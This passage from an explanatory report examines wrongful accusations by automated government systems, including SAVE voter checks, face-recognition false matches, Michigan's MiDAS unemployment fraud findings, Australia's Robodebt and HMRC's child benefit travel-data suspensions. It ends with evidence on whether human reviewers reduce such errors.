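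In June 2026, a federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE, ruling that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. An appeals panel refused to suspend her order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September while the case continues. The majority reasoned that the order prevented officials from using SAVE to check individual voters, which federal law allows even in the last 90 days before an election. Three justices dissented, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson criticised the majority for ignoring the harm to naturalised citizens. The Court has not yet decided whether the expanded system is lawful.

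States were therefore able to use SAVE before the November midterm elections. In October, Utah sent ballots covering only the federal races to more than 4,000 voters who had not answered its letters, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

The Justice Department also asked California to set aside the ballots of 20,930 suspected noncitizens on a list drawn from federal data. A federal appeals court refused on 30 October to order this, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). In an analysis filed by opponents of the list, researchers could not match 42% of the names on it to the state's current voter file. This doesn't mean 42% were citizens, since some people may have left the voter file and the researchers may have failed to match others. The researchers identified at least 22 people who appeared to be citizens.

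### Searching for a face

Face-recognition software has the same problem with coincidence when it searches a large collection of photos. It turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. Let *m* be the probability that the photo of a stranger passes this threshold, and *N* the number of strangers in the database. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *m*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *m*)^*N*, so:

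probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

The table shows the result when *m* is one in a million.

| People in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Real comparisons are not fully independent. The database may contain a suspect's brother, and a blurred photo can resemble many people. As in fraud detection, a higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. Some police systems use no threshold and return the most similar faces even when the suspect isn't in the database.

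The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software from many developers. In its 2018 evaluation, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in a database of 12 million in fewer than 0.2% of searches with good portrait photos. That figure doesn't show how often the software returns a stranger when the right person isn't in the database. A still from a shop camera is also usually much worse than a portrait.

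False matches are also more common for some groups than others. In a 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST found that false-positive rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, although some algorithms had much smaller differences. In American police photos, the rates were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for Black and Asian people. If the false-match rate *m* is ten times higher for one group, a search among 100,000 members of that group has a 63% chance of a false match instead of 10%.

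In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face search using a poor-quality still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving-licence photo. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of six photos. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the search had returned Williams for his resemblance to the man in the still. Police held him for about 30 hours. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face search alone.

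A shop that scans everyone who enters makes far more comparisons than a detective with one photo. With 1,000 visitors a day and 10,000 photos on its watchlist, it makes 10 million comparisons daily. If the false match rate per comparison, *m*, is one in a million, the shop can expect ten false alerts a day, however few shoplifters come in.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American stores. According to a 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft because of false matches. One of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl. A single watchlist photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked how often its alerts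 were wrong.

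## What happened when Michigan and Australia let computers make the accusation?

An agency can match the correct wage total to the right person and still accuse her wrongly. Benefits usually depend on what she earned in a particular week or fortnight, but employers often report pay for a whole quarter or year. Michigan and Australia both estimated her pay for the shorter periods by dividing the total equally. If she did not answer a letter about a resulting discrepancy, both governments treated it as proven. Michigan then imposed a fraud penalty and Australia a debt, often before anyone had looked at the evidence.

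### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live on 1 October 2013, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let it decide fraud cases until August 2015. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. State law defines fraud as an overpayment that results from an intentional false statement or omission, so the agency had to establish both the overpayment and the intent.

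MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing claimants' records with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break these wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and drew benefits for the other nine. She truthfully reported no earnings for those nine weeks, but MiDAS assigned $400 to each.

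Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, said this had happened to her. The agency decided that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and had received $362 too much in each. It charged her $23,530, including the penalty. The formula would produce identical weekly figures, but so would a fixed salary. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy case.

After flagging a claim, MiDAS generated a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. The others received a letter at their last known address. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so many of these people no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency did not record this, and MiDAS kept sending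 letters to the same addresses.

The form asked claimants whether they had intentionally provided false information. It also asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and gave a list of answers to choose from. If a claimant ticked "I needed the money", or said someone else had filed the claim or reported for her, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information.

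Claimants had 10 days to answer a questionnaire online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it reviewed were based on an unreturned questionnaire. Failing to reply can be evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to do it than innocent ones, and the agency had no basis for assuming this about people who might never have seen the questionnaire.

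MiDAS then sent notices and a bill. The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice if the overpayment was below $500, and interest was 1% a month. The notices explained why the agency believed it had overpaid a claimant, but not why it believed she had lied. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent demands for payment and issued orders to seize her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

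Patti Jo Cahoo owed $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 because she had not answered a questionnaire in her online account. She admitted in testimony that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. By the time the agency overturned its finding in February 2017, she had filed for bankruptcy.

CSG had proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and that an examiner review it, according to another ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. Even this design would have favoured the software, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also suggested making clear to claimants that they had to reply, but the agency's new form did not warn them that silence would lead to a finding of fraud.

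Some accusations came from missing records. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data while moving it from a 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately reported that he quit his job in August 2013, but the agency still accused him of fraud. At a hearing in April 2014, its representative conceded that he had not committed fraud. Another claimant had faxed in a form, but it went into a filing system that MiDAS could not read.

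A claimant could also trigger a flag by averaging her own pay. According to Northern Express (2025), a woman named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks, reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong

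The agency finished its first review in November 2016, working with the US Department of Labor. It re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact number as 20,965. The widely quoted claim that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from this review, but the agency still had more than 30,000 other findings to review.

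In 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review reached the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covers all such findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| Findings re-examined | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review (2016), computer only | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
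| Final count (2017), computer only | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final count (2017), referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final count (2017), total | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The total number of reversals comes from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. If the 40,195 computer-only findings include all 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest.

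Unlike most reversal rates, these cover people who had not appealed, including those who never knew they had been accused. The table excludes another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

However, a reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to answer the questionnaire, including any against people who had committed fraud. The Department of Labor had also disallowed the use of averaged wages to prove fraud, so reviewers reversed findings based on them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do or never did. The 70% is therefore the share of fraud findings that did not meet the agency's later standard of proof.

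The share of people who had received the correct benefits is lower. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Its interim figures make this hard to believe for the cases that staff had worked on. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in such cases. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, which cannot show whether someone worked in a week for which they claimed benefits. The agency established in only 5% of the cases that there had been no overpayment, but in many of the others it probably did not know whether there had been one.

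### Did Michigan's investigators prevent errors?

The agency reversed 85% of the computer-only findings but only 44% of those it had referred to an investigator. Investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Many computer-only cases involved people who had not replied, and reviewers overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply. The cases sent to investigators may have had more evidence to begin with.

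The comparison also leaves out the wrong flags that investigators caught, because a rejected flag led to no fraud finding and so is not among the 22,589. Suppose investigators had received 100 flags of the same quality as the computer-only findings, 85 of them wrong and 15 correct. If they kept all 15 correct flags, they would have had to reject 73 of the wrong ones for 44% of their findings (12 of 27) to be wrong. Investigators that good would have been a strong argument for human review. But the agency's announcements do not include the number of flags investigators rejected, so the 44% can't show whether they were that good.

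It is unclear which cases a person decided. In January 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) said that staff had been involved in the remaining 30,000 or so cases and had contacted the claimants. By August, the agency counted only 22,589 cases as referred to an investigator, while the computer-only group had grown by almost 18,000. The total had grown by only about 9,000, so the agency must have moved thousands of cases from one group to the other. In connection with the earlier lawsuit, the agency also estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings had potentially been "auto-adjudicated", as the claimants in that case used the term.

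The confusion is understandable because staff and software could each carry out almost any step in a case. Employees who decided a case themselves used the same rules as MiDAS, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. One claimant's file showed an employee's username for the early steps, but the system completed the final ones within seconds, outside office hours.

The 44% does show that a person's involvement did not guarantee a sound finding. The agency's review overturned about 9,900 accusations that had gone to an investigator.

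### Refunds and lasting harm

Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases that August. It settled the suit in February 2017, agreeing to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, to obtain wage records that it could assign to a particular week, and to delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). State law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

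By August 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. This amount understates the harm, because the agency often had not yet collected the money it demanded. In the interim review, it owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it reversed. People could still lose their credit rating, file for bankruptcy or face prosecution over a penalty they had never paid. In July 2017, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. InsuranceNewsNet's *State of Michigan announces settlement of civil rights class action* reports that the state later settled a class action over the money claimants had lost.

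Meanwhile, a fund that included penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Because the agency earned four dollars in penalties for every dollar of overpayment, it had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes.

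### Australia's Robodebt

Australia had compared benefit records with tax data for years before it automated the process. Its Department of Human Services picked out about 20,000 files a year that had the largest discrepancies and were most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the person. If this did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department raised a debt only after these steps, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

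The scheme later known as Robodebt ran in several versions from July 2015 to November 2019. The department originally planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had reviewed before. Officers had already checked the most suspicious files from those years, and the Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. So the department was extending its checks to files where real overpayments were smaller and probably rarer.

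The law required the department to calculate benefits from a person's actual income in each fortnight, but employers had to report only a total for the financial year. Robodebt spread this total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had stated, which could be the whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, a total of A$26,000. She then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, her earnings became A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she had earned nothing.

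Suppose that people could earn A$200 a fortnight without losing benefits, and lost 50 cents for each additional dollar. With an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate that her benefit should have been A$400 lower. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,200, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$5,720, even though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the half-year when she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she received no benefits then.

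Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People on benefits are less likely than most to have such steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students are especially likely to get a wrong result, because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide.

To stop the debt, the person had to disprove the calculation. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and it told its officers to send callers back to the website.

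Replying to the letter could make matters worse. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and many did, because the annual figure was correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average it. The website also sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it did not recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same employer.

### Unlawful debts and compensation

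The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These totals average about A$4,070 claimed per person and about A$1,970 recovered from each person who paid. The government later cancelled the debts and refunded the money.

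All these debts were unlawful because the government had no legal basis for claiming money on averaged income alone, but the 433,000 people had not necessarily all received the correct benefits. The settlement has a separate category for people whose debts the department later recalculated by another method and found to be at least as large as the amount it had taken. As in Michigan, the number of accusations made without proper evidence is much better known than the number of people who owed nothing.

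The department had received warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during his 2017 inquiry into the scheme. That inquiry concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully,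 and the scheme continued for another two and a half years. The commission cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Royal Commission as calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also noted that its evidence pointed to very little welfare fraud. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

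Its inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents that were unavailable when the victims settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. The victims reopened the case, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who had repaid money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

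Compensation cannot repair some of the harm. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and their mothers campaigned for years. The Federal Court noted many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts. The new settlement also covers people close to those who died, if they developed a psychiatric illness after the death.

The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to The New Daily, the scheme has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

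### What could a reviewer have caught?

Both schemes used a formula that could attribute income to people who had not earned it, made the accused person responsible for correcting any error, and imposed a penalty without requiring anyone to check the case first. Restoring the check alone would not have been enough, because a reviewer who has to follow the formula will reproduce its errors. In 2015, before the online system was ready, Australian staff carried out a version of Robodebt by hand, and they too used the tax data to raise a debt when someone did not respond.

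Michigan's interim figures give a rough idea of what better reviewing could have achieved. Most of the reversals in cases with staff involvement concerned averaged wages, which the agency's own rules had allowed. In 15% of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 5% they found no overpayment. A more careful investigator could probably have caught both groups under the original rules, but they make up only a fifth of the reversals. Another 7.5% depended on information that arrived after the original decision. To prevent most of the errors, the agency had to stop averaging wages or require its investigators to obtain weekly pay records.

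A reviewer could more easily have questioned the assumption about silence. Michelle Davison, another claimant in the Michigan lawsuit, had probably moved out by the time the agency sent a questionnaire to her old address in October 2014. A later notice to the same address came back as undeliverable. In December, she telephoned the agency with her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in her file, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it, so the software had not acted unsupervised. The agency had the returned letter, but under its rules a missing reply was enough for a finding of fraud. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

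MiDAS had no suitable rule for proving intent. An investigator who spoke to a claimant could at least judge whether she had misunderstood the form. The Australian department could claim a debt without proving intent, but its 10% penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered this.

Reviewers of individual cases also had little power to stop the schemes. Michigan's administrative judges were throwing out MiDAS findings by April 2014, and some sharply criticized the software, but the agency continued for another 16 months. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using the method on everyone who had not appealed.

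The Australian scheme would also have made no financial sense if staff had checked each case properly. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and on most people either replying online or accepting the debt. The department had evidence from its 2015 pilots that this would go wrong, since only about 40% of the people it wrote to had made contact. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

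## What happened when Britain removed a check from its child benefit scheme?

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), piloted a search for parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. Unlike the department behind Robodebt, it fully evaluated its pilot. The results looked good, but HMRC changed the process before expanding it. In autumn 2025 it stopped payments to thousands of families who still lived in the UK.

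HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week. Families normally lose their entitlement after eight weeks living abroad, according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, and parents are supposed to report a move. HMRC doesn't ask parents to confirm that they still qualify until a child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family has left the UK.

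### What the travel records show

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of the scheme in its investigation *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC sent claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office searched its passenger records for them and returned a match for anyone who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

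Most of these records come from details airlines submit before a flight, so they show who intended to travel. Britain doesn't currently collect border-control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems didn't hold its arrivals data. Someone with a flight out and no recorded flight back therefore looked like an emigrant. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who changed a business trip without cancelling the outward flight.

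Other claimants did fly out, but came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the flight data didn't cover. People in Northern Ireland can fly back to Dublin and cross the land border, which also leaves no record of their return. Some travel records had been attached to the wrong person. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

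### A promising pilot

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them after simple checks, for example because the claimant had died or was a government employee posted overseas. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn. They found signs that 527 people still worked in the UK, so HMRC kept paying them. It suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually judged 2,245 ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

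If people with UK jobs are counted as eligible, the travel data had therefore wrongly matched 1,938 people. They made up about 1% of the sample but 46% of the matches, because parents who had left were almost as rare as the errors. HMRC found only 1.1% of the sample ineligible.

The payroll check caught 27% of the wrong matches. It could not help parents who were self-employed or had no job. Even with the check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible.

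HMRC still considered the pilot a success because 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit work. HMRC also thought the 61% rate supported suspending payments immediately.

### Dropping the check

HMRC had planned to run the expanded scheme with staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, because someone living abroad can still receive an occupational pension or be a director of a British company. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a different reason, saying that HMRC had wanted to streamline the process as it expanded.

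Operations staff, analysts and policy officials made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. They did no formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. A cross-government board was about to approve wider use of the data, but HMRC didn't tell it about the decision. The board's remit didn't require HMRC to do so, although the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes.

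The same workshop lengthened the form from the pilot's 14 questions to 73 for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC believes that most of the claimants received the longer form, which it never tested on anyone before sending it out.

In a third change, made by accident, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. Parents could now come under suspicion for an absence that had ended years earlier, in some cases before the child was born.

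HMRC began by opening 200 to 400 new enquiries a week in August 2025. In the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240, more than in the whole pilot. The pilot had needed just 15 investigators, according to *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025). By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments on 23,794 claims.

### Who looked at the cases?

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's entitlement. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance, and assessed the evidence that claimants sent in.

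But the staff who suspended a payment had little besides the match to go on. They had not checked the payroll records or heard from the claimant, who learned of the enquiry from the letter that told her the money had stopped. An employee in that position can catch an obvious mistake, such as a claim that has already ended, but can't tell whether a mother has emigrated or has come home by ferry.

If she didn't reply within a month, HMRC could end her benefit. Failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a family that has moved abroad is less likely to see a letter sent to its British address. But a family still living in Britain can also miss a letter, or give up on a form with 73 questions.

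### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, whether or not payments stopped. The last two rows of the table cover only suspended claims.

| | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
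| Payroll check showed UK work | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended but eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The National Audit Office's press release for the investigation, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure excludes the 5,327 claimants whose payments HMRC also suspended before clearing them through the payroll check.

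The ineligible share of matches fell from 54% to 38%, probably in part because the longer search period brought in people who had been away years ago and returned. Dropping the check doesn't explain the fall, because both percentages include the people whom the payroll check cleared. HMRC instead cites its decision, once the problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Some ineligible claimants may have kept their benefit that way. The later payroll check was also less thorough than the pilot's, and HMRC gave claimants the benefit of the doubt when applying it.

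Removing the check increased the number of eligible people who lost their money while they waited. If HMRC had run even the simple version first, it could have avoided suspending payments to at least the 5,327. It would still have suspended payments to thousands of other eligible families, so restoring the check was only part of the remedy.

Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants (90%) eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if anything like 90% of those were wrong, counting them separately would have revealed it. Northern Ireland accounts for little of the national total, and excluding it, about 60% of the suspensions were still wrong.

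### Why the January figures were different

Much of the press coverage used earlier figures that Marks gave MPs in January 2026, published in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). He said HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (71%) as eligible and found 1,109 (just under 5%) non-compliant. About 5,600 cases were still open. PublicTechnology reported that HMRC had restored payments to almost three-quarters of the people affected.

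The 5% was low mainly because HMRC settled the eligible cases first. A parent who is still in the country can telephone or send a bank statement, but one who has left may never answer, so HMRC has to wait for the deadline to pass. By the end of December, it had finished 93% of the enquiries that eventually ended in the claimant's favour but only 10% of the others. Marks told the committee that the people in the open cases had not responded, and predicted that the final ineligible share would be between 30% and 50%.

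Timing doesn't explain the 71%, because a count of people already confirmed as eligible should not fall later. In a September letter to the committee, Marks (2026) wrote that there were 12,800 eligible claimants at the end of December, over 4,000 fewer than he had told MPs. He did not explain the revision there. In February, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) had said in *Child Benefit* that HMRC was checking the accuracy of its data. The number of enquiries in Northern Ireland also changed, from the 346 Tomlinson reported in January to 826.

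By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, so 61% of the suspensions it had resolved were wrong. The true share could be higher, because HMRC probably judged most of the 9,300 ineligible because they had not replied. The number judged ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600 in January and February, when HMRC was closing the cases of people who had not replied, and some of those claimants later asked HMRC to reconsider and won. The true share could be lower if ineligible people used the telephone route.

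### The cost to claimants and the savings

HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong, after a growing number of calls and complaints in the press and from MPs. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, apologised, and gave claimants four more weeks to reply. It also trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored the 5,327 payments. HMRC introduced the simpler check within weeks, so it could probably have used it from the start.

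Eligible claimants received their missing payments in full, but HMRC could not tell the auditors how long they had waited on average. Its figures imply that about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the new year, at least two months after their payments stopped. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC cites the low number of complaints, but that count covers all its child benefit compliance work, and few parents who have just proved their case by phone are likely to write in afterwards.

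HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. That is more than £6,000 for each ineligible claim, or over two years of payments to a family with two children, so the estimate probably includes money that HMRC would otherwise have paid in later years. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, from more than twice as many ineligible claims. It has not yet calculated what the repairs cost.

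Very little of the £60 million depended on stopping payments before asking questions. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, some of which HMRC might have recovered.

The National Audit Office criticised how HMRC managed the rollout, but not the idea of using travel data. It concluded that HMRC must keep trying new ways to tackle fraud and "should not be deterred by this experience". The pilot supports that view, because the travel data led HMRC to more than 2,000 ineligible claimants whom its older methods did not reliably find, and a match that is wrong nearly half the time is still accurate enough to justify sending a letter.

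### The relaunch

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. Staff check payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and trains. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who left through Ireland, and children born after the absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and no longer requires letters from a school or doctor.

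HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week at first, and a separate team checked how every one was handled. It raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April, and must have raised it much further after that, because it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. It has since made the scheme part of its normal work.

HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases by then, and almost half of the claimants were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but the 39% includes people whom the payroll check would now remove before an enquiry opens. Without them, the first rollout's share is also about half. The new figures are therefore not evidence that the remaining enquiries are better targeted, although far fewer eligible people should lose money while HMRC investigates. The ineligible share may still rise, because cases in which nobody replies take longest to close.

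Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the roughly £350 million over five years that HMRC forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching further back in the travel records, with safeguards against opening enquiries about absences that ended before the family claimed.

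## Does a human reviewer reduce wrongful decisions?

HMRC staff made every child benefit suspension by hand, and about 60% were wrong. Michigan's agency later reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software had made alone and 44% of those referred to an investigator. Human involvement was clearly not enough to prevent wrongful decisions in either scheme. In other settings, people have caught most of a system's mistakes, so it matters what reviewers can find out and what they are allowed to do about it.

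### What a person can add

Reviewers can obtain facts that are missing from the files. A phone call to an employer, for example, may show that a bonus arrived early. Reviewers can also recognise exceptions that the rule writers didn't foresee, such as a claimant who didn't answer a letter because she had moved to a homeless shelter.

There is some good evidence that people and software can do better together than either does alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which child-protection workers received an algorithm's risk assessment while deciding which cases to investigate. Child injury admissions fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that combining workers and the algorithm would work better than automation, but the trial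 had no fully automated group to test this. The injury figure doesn't show how many families the workers investigated without cause.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a task closer to benefit fraud. A court gives a default judgment against a defendant who has not responded, so the reviewer has to check one side's papers without hearing from the other, much like an official whose letter to a claimant has gone unanswered. People working alone did worse than an AI assistant on every requirement they checked. When they worked with the assistant, they caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

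### Green's objection

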